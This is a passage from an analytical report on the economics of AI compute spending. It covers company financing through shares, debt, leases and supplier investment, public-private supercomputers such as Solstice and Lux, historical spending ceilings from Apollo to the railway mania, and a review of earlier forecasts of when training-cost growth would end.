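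The company never has to repay this money, but the amount depends on the share price. At $41.50 a share, the same sale would have raised half as much. Investors can also object to the spending itself. After the four large companies published their third-quarter results, their combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

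Debt lets a company spend future revenue now. A company with $40 billion a year to spare can borrow $60 billion at 8 percent interest and buy a $100 billion cluster this year, but next year it will have only $35.2 billion left after interest. To keep spending $100 billion a year, it has to borrow more every year, and lenders will allow that only while they expect its revenue to grow. A single loan therefore raises spending only once, and continued growth in spending requires growing revenue or ever larger loans.

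Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies' capital spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion that year, about $163 billion more than their own cash could cover.

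### Leasing and supplier financing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. A lease turns a $50 billion purchase into payments of about $15 billion a year, so a developer can use a cluster it could not have bought, though the cluster's owner still has to raise the $50 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes one arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The guarantee reassures lenders who might have hesitated to rely on a five-year-old AI company.

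Who bears the loss if demand falls depends on the terms of the lease. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. If it did, SpaceX would be left with the chips. Where a contract can't be cancelled, Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computing. It has a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036.

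Suppliers also finance their customers' purchases. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of private shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's $95 billion sale of securities.

Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company gets its $10 billion back, so it has in effect swapped $3 billion of production for a $10 billion stake. The customer has $10 billion more to spend without having made any new sales. This works like a discount that the customer pays for in shares, but it would appear as higher spending in a record of contract prices. The chip company's profit and willingness to take risks limit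 how much it can invest this way. If demand for AI falls, it loses sales at the same time as its shares in the customer lose value.

### Solstice, Discovery and shared machines

Government laboratories have started to use company money too. NVIDIA (2025) announced in October that it would work with Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, at Argonne National Laboratory. Companies would pay for part of Solstice and use part of its capacity. A smaller machine, Equinox, would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs.

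The Department of Energy could hardly have paid for Solstice through its usual process. The Next Platform guessed that the machine would cost $6 billion. Together with the $4 billion it estimated for Discovery, Oak Ridge's next big machine, that is more than the Office of Science's annual budget. The publication inferred that the department would have companies build the machines and then rent part of them, probably for more than it would cost to own them.

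If the machine in the $50 billion example were scaled down to $6 billion, buying it and running it for five years would cost $7.2 billion. Renting it for the same period would cost $9.1 billion, or 27 percent more, because the private owner wants a return, but it would require much less money at the start. Renting half the capacity would cost about $0.9 billion a year, or 11 percent of the Office of Science's budget. The department could pay that out of yearly appropriations, but it would have to cut other research or get a larger budget.

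Raising the private money seems to have taken time. In July 2026, nine months after the announcement, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help to build a centre with 100,000 GPUs. The centre is probably Solstice or its successor, since the laboratory, supplier and number of chips are the same. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of privately financed investment over 18 months. Argonne also asked whether organisations would reserve capacity. Advance customers make a private investment easier to finance, but a laboratory doesn't need them when a government appropriation pays for the machine.

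Lux, a smaller shared machine at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD chips, and AMD paid part of the cost. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Energy Department's AI research programme and the other half to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* describes AMD's half as up for sale. The TOP500 lists Lux at 221 petaflop/s, but the government gets only about half of that capacity. As such partnerships spread, anyone who uses the list to measure public computing will overcount it.

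Discovery may be closer to an ordinary purchase. If the lower reported price of $500 million is right, it will cost less than Frontier did. At $4 billion, it would cost nearly half the Office of Science's yearly budget, and the Department of Energy would almost certainly need partners.

Sharing machines with a partner lets the government get larger ones than it could afford alone, but makes them depend on the AI market. If the partner can't sell its half, it may delay the next phase or ask for better terms. High demand is also a problem, because the partner could earn more by renting the same chips to an AI developer.

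### Growing revenue and a possible downturn

The optimistic view is that revenue frees AI companies from the spending limit that government supercomputers faced. A faster machine at Livermore didn't increase the lab's budget, and flagship prices grew only 1.06x a year after inflation. Anthropic, by contrast, gained customers as its models improved and used the revenue to rent more chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by outbidding other users of AI chips. They use 15 to 20 percent of the world's supply, so they could expand at most five- to sevenfold this way. Epoch AI calculates that if the two keep growing a third faster than the world total, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. Once they use the whole supply, their computing can grow only as fast as the industry's.

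Anthropic's contracts show how much revenue growth the companies are counting on. It has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would average $90 billion a year. For that to be 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $164 billion a year, about twice the annualised rate of October 2026. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, a pace that would double it in less than six months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic will easily pay for its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

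Growth showed some signs of slowing by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 140 percent in the second quarter, three times as fast as in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow in October and November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that investors still paid more than Anthropic's target price in its IPO, although the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October.

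Anthropic could survive a pause in growth for some time. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before it raised the $118 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, and the combined $250 billion would cover more than three years of payments at that level. Its suppliers may be financially weaker. Khaleej Times quotes Anthropic's warning that they depend on outside financing to buy chips and build sites, and that without it they may deliver late, deliver less or charge more.

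Fixed commitments make spending on new clusters fall much more sharply than revenue in a downturn. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion and must spend $60 billion on contracts and interest, leaving $20 billion for staff and $20 billion for new clusters. If revenue falls by a fifth and staff costs stay the same, it has nothing left for new clusters. With no fixed contracts, it could have cut every kind of spending by a fifth. Debt and long leases therefore raise the limit on cluster spending while revenue grows and lower it when revenue falls.

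Company budgets would remain above government ones even after a severe cut. At the growth rates for 2019 to 2025, the cost of a leading company cluster rose about 76-fold and that of a leading public machine about sixfold. A company that then cut its budget by 90 percent would still spend nearly eight times what it did in 2019. But its budget would need more than three years to return to its peak, even if it doubled every year.

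## Spending limits in the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other large projects

Revenue, share sales and borrowing set no fixed limit on AI budgets, so some analysts look for one in history. They take a group of similar projects, find the largest share of the economy that any of them reached, and expect AI spending to stop growing near that share. This method, called reference-class reasoning, doesn't require a forecast of AI revenue, but the answer depends on which projects count as similar and on whether the AI spending being compared is that of a cluster, a company or the whole industry.

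A new project can also exceed the past record. If six projects come from the same distribution, the last has a one-in-six chance of being the largest. An analyst who treats the record of the first five as a limit has the same chance of being wrong, even with a well-chosen reference class.

### The cost of large public projects

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) is the most useful official comparison. It covers the American atomic bomb, the moon landings and the energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. The table converts the study's figures to 2024 dollars using consumer prices. The table also includes the International Space Station, using a figure from Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending*, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993.

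| Project | Total cost | Highest yearly cost | Peak share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $32 billion | about $15 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $143 billion | $29 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $172 billion | about $10 billion | 0.1% |
| International Space Station, 1984–2011 | $150 billion | $5 billion on average | below 0.05% |
| Superconducting Super Collider | $24 billion planned | $1.4 billion | 0.01% |

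(The Manhattan Project's highest yearly cost is estimated from its share of GDP.) Two newer projects, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva and the ITER fusion reactor in France, use an even smaller share of any one country's GDP because many countries split the cost. A $30 billion project built over 15 years costs an average of $2 billion a year, or about 0.006 percent of American GDP in 2026.

Shares of GDP are more reliable here than dollar totals because they compare spending and output in the same year, so they need no price index. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the programme's cost at $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time, a third more than the Congressional Research Service's figure, partly because it includes buildings, salaries and overheads. After inflation the gap is much wider, with Dreier's figure at $263.8 billion in 2019 dollars and the Service's at $98 billion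 in 2008 dollars. General prices rose by only about a fifth between those years. Most of the remaining difference comes from Dreier's use of an index of NASA's own costs, which has risen faster than other prices.

Annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, which would be about $126 billion in 2026. The two programmes stopped for reasons unrelated to that percentage, so the match is not evidence of a natural limit on what a country will pay for one project.

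### Why Apollo's budget fell

Congress funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. The programme's budget then rose tenfold within a few years, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. It peaked in fiscal 1966, when Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. The first landing came in July 1969 and the last in December 1972.

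Engineers have to design, build and test a spacecraft before it flies, so costs normally peak before the flights. Apollo's early peak therefore doesn't show that Congress had lost interest. The Saturn V rockets, the command and service modules and the lunar modules cost $12.3 billion in the dollars of the time, or 63 percent of the total, while flight operations cost $1.6 billion.

No equally large programme followed because the goal had been reached. In its budget proposal of 1973, quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no money for fiscal 1974. The Manhattan Project had ended similarly in 1946, after the bomb worked and the war was over.

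Computing has no final goal comparable to the moon landing. Once Oak Ridge had an exascale machine, it began planning a faster one, and AI developers follow each model with a larger one. The budget of a project that ends when it reaches its goal, as Apollo's did, is therefore a poor guide to when spending on large computers will end.

### The cancellation of the Super Collider

The Super Collider was to accelerate protons around a 54-mile tunnel in Texas and smash them together. Its supporters first put the cost at a little over $4 billion. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993), the *Washington Post* reported in 1989 that technical problems could add 30 percent. The estimate had reached $8 billion by June 1992, when the House voted 232 to 181 to stop the project, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Drop Costly Super Collider* (1992) reported. The collider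 survived that vote, but its estimated cost rose to $11 billion.

The House voted against the Superconducting Super Collider again in June 1993, by 280 to 150. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who proposed the amendment, mainly cited the $300 billion federal deficit, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). The same week, the House spared the much more expensive space station by a single vote. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports both results. In October the House voted 282 to 143 to end the collider, and this time the Senate agreed. The government had spent about $2 billion, and the project was one-fifth complete.

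Cancelling the super collider saved no money at first. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reported that the $640 million Congress had set aside for the project that year would be spent on shutting it down. That sum was about 0.2 percent of the deficit and 0.01 percent of GDP, roughly a fortieth of Apollo's peak share of GDP.

A project with stronger support could survive a larger increase in cost. The Manhattan Project cost 15 times its original estimate of $148 million, while the estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled, less than tripled. The bomb was developed in secret during a war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. Congress voted publicly on the collider's funding every year, when the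 deficit was large and other expensive science projects were competing for money.

Federal energy research lost funding during the 1980s because oil prices fell and the crisis that had justified it passed. These cases suggest that a public project can stop at almost any share of GDP, depending on whether a majority still wants it. Two projects with exceptional support reached 0.4 percent of GDP before they finished.

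### British railways and American telecoms

Investors pay for AI clusters because they expect a profit, as investors in Britain's railways did in the 1840s. Railway investment peaked at 7 percent of GDP, or half of all investment in the country, according to *Railway Mania*, an article by the consultancy FocusEconomics. Investors put £44 million into railways in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. The two figures imply a British GDP of about £630 million, which is plausible for the time.

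The mathematician Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, puts the capital invested in the railways at 15 to 20 percent of GDP, apparently for the whole episode. Over the roughly five years it lasted, that averages 3 to 4 percent a year. Comparing his total with a single year of AI spending would make the railway investment look several times larger than it was.

Railway shares lost 64 percent of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The companies had overestimated demand. Between 1845 and 1850 the network grew 2.6-fold, but revenue per mile fell by 40 percent, so total revenue rose only 1.6-fold. Construction continued for several years after share prices began to fall, because companies had already committed to building the lines.

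The American telecoms boom around 2000 was much smaller relative to the economy. Investment peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), and at about 1.5 percent according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Investment then collapsed, and a mild recession followed.

The size of an investment boom doesn't reliably predict how much the economy slows when it ends. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compared six investment booms in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. Economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the booms ended. The largest slowdown followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, although the Japanese property boom and the Australian mining boom were both more than twice as large relative to GDP.

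These private booms don't show a clear limit on spending either. Telecom spending stayed below 2 percent of GDP, while spending on American housing reached 6.6 percent in 2005, by Slok's figures, and spending on British railways reached 7 percent.

### AI's share of GDP in 2026

Whether AI spending has already passed the historical records depends on the measure. The table uses Wachter and Wachter's projection of $31.5 trillion for American GDP in 2026.

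| What the figure covers | Spending in a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, if its owner had paid for it all in one year | $36 billion | 0.11% |
| Amazon, increase in capital spending since 2022 | $136 billion | 0.43% |
| Amazon, all capital spending | $200 billion | 0.63% |
| AI data centres and equipment in the United States, early 2026 | about $440 billion | 1.4% |
| Five large technology companies, all capital spending worldwide | $755 billion | 2.4% |

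At 0.11 percent of GDP, Colossus 2 is far below Apollo's peak. A single cluster would have to cost about 3.5 times as much to reach 0.4 percent. If the hardware cost of leading clusters kept growing as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025, that would take about two years.

The Manhattan Project is arguably better compared with a whole company, because it paid for a laboratory at Los Alamos and two separate ways of making bomb fuel, at Oak Ridge and Hanford. By this measure, AI spending has caught up. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each forecast capital spending for 2026 above 0.4 percent of American GDP. Some of that money is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. If Amazon's non-AI spending stayed at $64 billion, its total capital spending in 2022, the remaining $136 billion of its 2026 forecast would be almost the same share of GDP as Apollo's peak. This estimate is rough,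 because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and Amazon's other needs may have grown.

Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* describes the AI boom as vastly larger than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. That is true of the whole industry, but it compares many competing companies with a single government programme. Al Jazeera's comparison has the same problem, and its AI total of $1.6 trillion is also harder to compare because it covers corporate investment worldwide from 2013 to 2024. An industry total is better compared with the railway and telecoms booms, which also involved many companies.

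Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 percent suits that comparison better than the 2.4 percent because it covers only investment in the United States, as telecoms figures normally do. The AI boom has doubled it from 0.7 percent. Epoch AI adds together spending on data centre construction, an estimate for networking equipment, and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its trend from 2015 to 2022. By this measure, AI investment had reached about the level of the telecoms peak by early 2026 and was a fifth of the railway peak.

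The 2.4 percent figure compares the five companies' worldwide spending with American GDP, a mismatch that Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The companies, which include Oracle, also sell and raise money around the world, so world GDP is a reasonable alternative. Their spending is about 0.6 percent of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion. The four largest have since raised their planned spending, but by no more than 0.2 percent of American GDP.

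These shares would have three problems even if AI data centres were counted perfectly. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that company totals miss some leased data centres. The totals also cover only five companies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller data centre owners spent another $38 billion in 2025, a tenth of what the five spent. Finally, much of the equipment is imported, so investment worth 1.4 percent of GDP adds less than that to American output.

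### Public projects or private booms

The Congressional Research Service compared the three programmes it studied by how threatened the country felt, how clear the goal was and who would use the result. The sense of threat applies best to AI, since both companies and governments fear falling behind rivals. The goal of AI development is less clear. The government itself was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, so neither had to make money, but AI companies need paying customers, as the railways did.

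Public projects are still the better comparison for government supercomputers, which also depend on appropriations. They would become relevant to AI too if a government paid for a cluster for national security reasons. In that case 0.4 percent of GDP would be a useful figure, since the United States has twice spent that much on a project it considered urgent.

Private booms resemble AI in how companies raise money and compete. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Suppose four companies have equal chances of winning a market worth $100 billion, and one of them can raise its chance from 25 to 40 percent by spending another $10 billion. The extra chance is worth $15 billion, so the company spends the money. But its rivals together lose $15 billion of expected value, and the market is no larger. Each company has the same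 incentive, so together they invest too much. Using data from company accounts, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times where demand is less elastic.

This race could push spending past any earlier record, but it also makes a reversal more likely. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, makes a similar comparison with canals, railways and the internet. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the bank as saying that those booms ended with investment falling and the whole economy in recession.

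Wachter and Wachter draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same spending, reasoning that companies would not invest this much unless they expected it to pay. In their model, the investment projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. If that happens, it matters much less what share of GDP earlier booms had reached when they stopped, because the AI sector and the economy will both have grown. But if each company is spending partly to take customers from the others, high investment is weaker evidence of high returns for the industry as a whole. Wachter and Wachter also write that if the productivity boom doesn't arrive, the AI buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

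Wachter and Wachter consider American railroads the closest precedent for AI investment. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Although 63 percent of it eventually went out of use, that happened decades later, after cars and highways had taken the traffic. A railway company could stop building and still run trains on the same track for decades, but chips don't last nearly as long. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so an owner with $1 trillion of it has to spend $250 billion a year to maintain that value. If the owner stopped buying chips, less than a third of the original value would be left after four years.

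The large technology companies can also use profits from their older businesses to keep investing in AI through a few bad years. Britain's railways in the 1840s, by contrast, got almost all their money from individual investors, and most of the new lines had no income until they opened.

Using the railway share as the limit instead of the telecoms share would move the date by only a few years, because AI spending is growing fast. The five companies' spending would have to grow 2.9-fold to reach 7 percent of American GDP. That would take about a year and a half if its share of GDP kept doubling each year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, or about three years if it grew 1.4x a year, as Wachter and Wachter project for 2027.

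A limit on the industry's total spending would not immediately limit the largest cluster, because one company could still put more of its budget into a single site. Colossus 2 cost less than 5 percent of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026. Amazon's $200 billion alone would pay for a site more than five times as expensive.

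## Forecasts from 2018 to 2024 of when AI spending growth would end

Several analysts have already tried to say when AI spending would reach a ceiling, and some of their dates have passed. Most took the cost of the largest training run of the day, assumed a growth rate and a ceiling, and solved for the time in between:

years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ cost today) ÷ log(annual growth factor of the cost)

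A training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on, because the owner can use the chips for other work before and after. Using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would cost about $3 billion, at the same ratio of rent to price as in the earlier example of a $50 billion cluster. This is a rough upper limit on the cost of a run on one site by mid-2026.

### OpenAI's trend and Carey's ceilings

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. The first version gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and early replies use that figure. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase, or 15 percent of the growth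 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The largest AI training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought the trend could continue for "several more years" but gave no end date.

Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated an end date in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He started with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, and put its computing cost at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a government would pay at most $200 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP, for one experiment, and a company at most $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research each year. On these assumptions, companies could keep up with the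 trend until 2022 or early 2023, and the US government until 2023 or 2024. Even new hardware that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add only three to four years.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel used the same data to explain why he expected progress to slow fairly soon. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He took the financial limit from Carey.

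### Carey's calculation with other growth rates

Carey's arithmetic contains a small mistake. At a doubling every 3.5 months, compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but his formula treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct number is about 1.03, so the mistake makes his dates only a few months too late.

The corrected calculation begins with the growth of compute, which is 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8x a year. Carey assumed that price-performance grew between 1.21x and 1.78x a year, and the 1.36x that Pilz and colleagues later measured falls within his range. The cost of the largest run therefore grows 10.8 ÷ 1.36, or 7.9x a year. Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, which takes

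log(20,000) ÷ log(7.9) = 4.8 years

from July 2018, or until spring 2023. The table repeats this with other doubling times and ceilings. A doubling every 5.8 months matches the 4.2x a year by which training compute grew between 2018 and 2024.

| Compute doubles every | Cost growth per year | Reaches $20 billion | Reaches $200 billion | Reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 7.9x | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
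| 5.8 months | 3.1x | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 12 months | 1.5x | 2038 | 2044 | 2050 |

At Carey's growth rate of 7.9x a year, a ceiling 100 times as high delays the end of spending growth by a little over two years, and raising the ceiling from 0.4 to 1 percent of GDP delays it by a few months. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.5 months to 5.8 delays the date when costs reach $200 billion by four years, and lengthening it to 12 months delays that date by 21 years.

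The ceiling affects the end date more when costs grow slowly. In the bottom row, raising the ceiling tenfold adds six years. Lowering the starting cost tenfold also adds six years, because the formula uses only the ratio of the ceiling to the starting cost.

### Why the 3.4-month trend ended

The trend ended long before anyone ran out of money. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a one-petaflop/s computer does in a day.) In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, used about the same amount. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days in 2020, so the record had doubled about once in a period when the trend would have doubled it nine times.

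Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated in *AI and Compute* that training GPT-3 cost $1.65 million on conservative assumptions, but thought $4.6 million more likely. Both figures are below Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and a company with $20 billion could have paid for a training run more than 4,000 times as expensive as GPT-3's. Carey was right that the trend would end, but the spending limit he calculated was not the cause.

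The history that OpenAI gave with its trend suggests a better explanation, which is that researchers made a one-time gain by catching up with budgets that large companies already had and chips that were already on sale. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two graphics cards (GPUs) in less than a week. Until 2014, most large training runs used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 some used up to 100. New training methods then made it practical to use many more.

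After that, larger runs required larger purchases and eventually new buildings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year and building a new data centre takes one to two years. If the compute needed doubled every 3.4 months, it would grow about 130-fold in two years of construction.

### Lohn and Musser's dates

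Lohn and Musser, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that a model on OpenAI's trend line would cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021. If the price of computing stayed constant, the cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, in October 2022. It would pass the cost of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

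They also expected the trend to pass Apollo's yearly cost in October 2024. They put that cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, or about $450 billion, but it peaked at 0.4 percent. They probably confused GDP with federal spending, since Apollo's $3.0 billion in 1966 was about 2.2 percent of federal spending. Correcting the mistake lowers the ceiling by a factor of 5.5 but makes the date only eight months earlier.

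An error in the estimated number of chips would shift the forecast date just as little. CSET calculated that by December 2025 a model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay that date by only a year, to December 2026.

Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had, noting that GPT-3 fell well below the 20,000 petaflop/s-days expected from the trend. Elsewhere they wrote that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their own figure of 600,000-fold growth between 2012 and 2020 works out to a doubling roughly every five months.

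Their main forecast was correct, since the old growth rate did not return. In June 2026, when continuing the old trend would have required all of American GDP, the most expensive run on one site cost at most about one ten-thousandth of that, though spending was still rising fast.

### Forecasts with slower growth

In a 2020 report on biological anchors for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, after which spending would rise with GDP at 3 percent a year. Spending would reach 1 percent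 of GDP around 2042 if it kept doubling every two years, or somewhat later with the slowdown.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median estimate for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. Their later figures implied a doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate a run would not cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP in 2021, until the 2130s. Hadshar explains that many of the forecasters estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

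Cotra's figure for 2025 was much closer. Under the assumptions used for Colossus 2, running all of Colossus for 100 days would have cost about $1 billion in 2025. The most expensive actual run probably cost less, since the largest known runs had used only a fraction of the largest clusters.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that training costs grew 3.1x a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, the cost would rise from $3.27 million in mid-2022 to a ceiling of $233 billion in 2032. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 2.3x to 3.6x, gives dates from 2031 to 2036. For large systems alone, the paper found growth of only 1.6x a year, which would reach the same ceiling 14 years later, in 2046.

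Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, gives an even more extreme example. He reports that the cost of training a frontier model rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024, or 5.7x a year. But AlphaGo Zero also dates from 2017, and Carey put the cost of its final run at about $3 million and of the whole experiment at up to $10 million. From those starting figures, costs grew only 1.5x to 1.8x a year. The cost of a run would reach $200 billion in 2028 at 5.7x a year, but not until between 2035 and 2040 at 1.5x to 1.8x.

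In 2024, Cottier and colleagues made a more careful estimate that spending grew 2.4x to 2.6x a year from 2016 to 2023. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolated this growth to $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, and called the 2035 figure implausible.

Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a similar warning in 2023. According to Fortune (2024), he said that the hardware cost of one new frontier model could theoretically exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s. The cost would have to grow about 3x a year from $200 million in 2024 to reach that level. Heim did not expect this to happen, and told the magazine that a run costing even 1 percent of GDP would need to produce something "quite good".

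In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a trillion-dollar cluster. That figure is the cost of buying the cluster, not of one training run, and is about 28 times the cost of Colossus 2. If the cost of leading clusters keeps growing 1.92x a year, a company would build a trillion-dollar cluster in 2031.

### The forecasts in late 2026

| Forecast | Starting cost | Cost growth per year | Ceiling | Date | Result by late 2026 |
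|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $10 million, 2018 | 5x to 8x | $20 billion | 2022–2023 | Too early |
| Carey, government | $10 million, 2018 | 5x to 8x | $200 billion | 2023–2024 | Too early |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 million, end of 2021 | 11.5x | US GDP | June 2026 | Trend broke first, as they expected |
| Cotra | $1 billion, 2025 | 1.4x | 1 percent of GDP | Early 2040s | Open |
| Epoch AI | $3.27 million, 2022 | 3.1x | $233 billion | 2032 | Open, costs ahead of forecast |
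| Heim | Not given by Fortune | About 3x, if $200 million in 2024 | US GDP | Mid-2030s | Open |
| World Commerce Review | Nearly $200 million, end of 2023 | 2.4x to 2.6x | None | $60 billion in 2030 | Open, roughly on course |

Carey's largest error was in the growth rate of compute. Using the actual rate moves his $20 billion date from 2022 to 2025. That is still too early, because his forecast started from AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually expensive for its time. A starting cost of $1 million would have moved the date to 2027.

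Carey's ceiling for companies was also too low. Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, ten times that ceiling. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 amount. But this money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises evidence from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that final training runs use only a minority of research compute. A company's total spending can therefore exceed Carey's ceiling even if no single training run costs $20 billion.

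Forecasts whose dates have not yet passed can be checked only against costs so far. Epoch AI's path implies that the largest training run in mid-2024 cost about $31 million. Martens's figure for that time was nearly $200 million, although the two estimates may price computing differently. Starting from Martens's figure, growth of 3.1x a year would lead to $233 billion in 2030 instead of 2032. The extrapolation in World Commerce Review, at 2.5x a year, gives about $2 billion for mid-2026, below the $3 billion upper limit.

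Cotra's assumed growth rate of 1.4x a year looks too slow so far, since the cost of leading clusters grew 1.92x a year. If the cost of a run grew 2.5x a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach 1 percent of GDP around 2031, more than ten years before Cotra's date. But a few years of faster growth can't refute a forecast for the 2040s, because growth could slow enough for costs to reach 1 percent of GDP when Cotra predicted.

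Spending is still too low to test any forecast that growth would end at 1 percent of GDP. If the most expensive training run cost $3 billion, that would be about a hundredth of that limit.

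## AI training compute if spending stops rising

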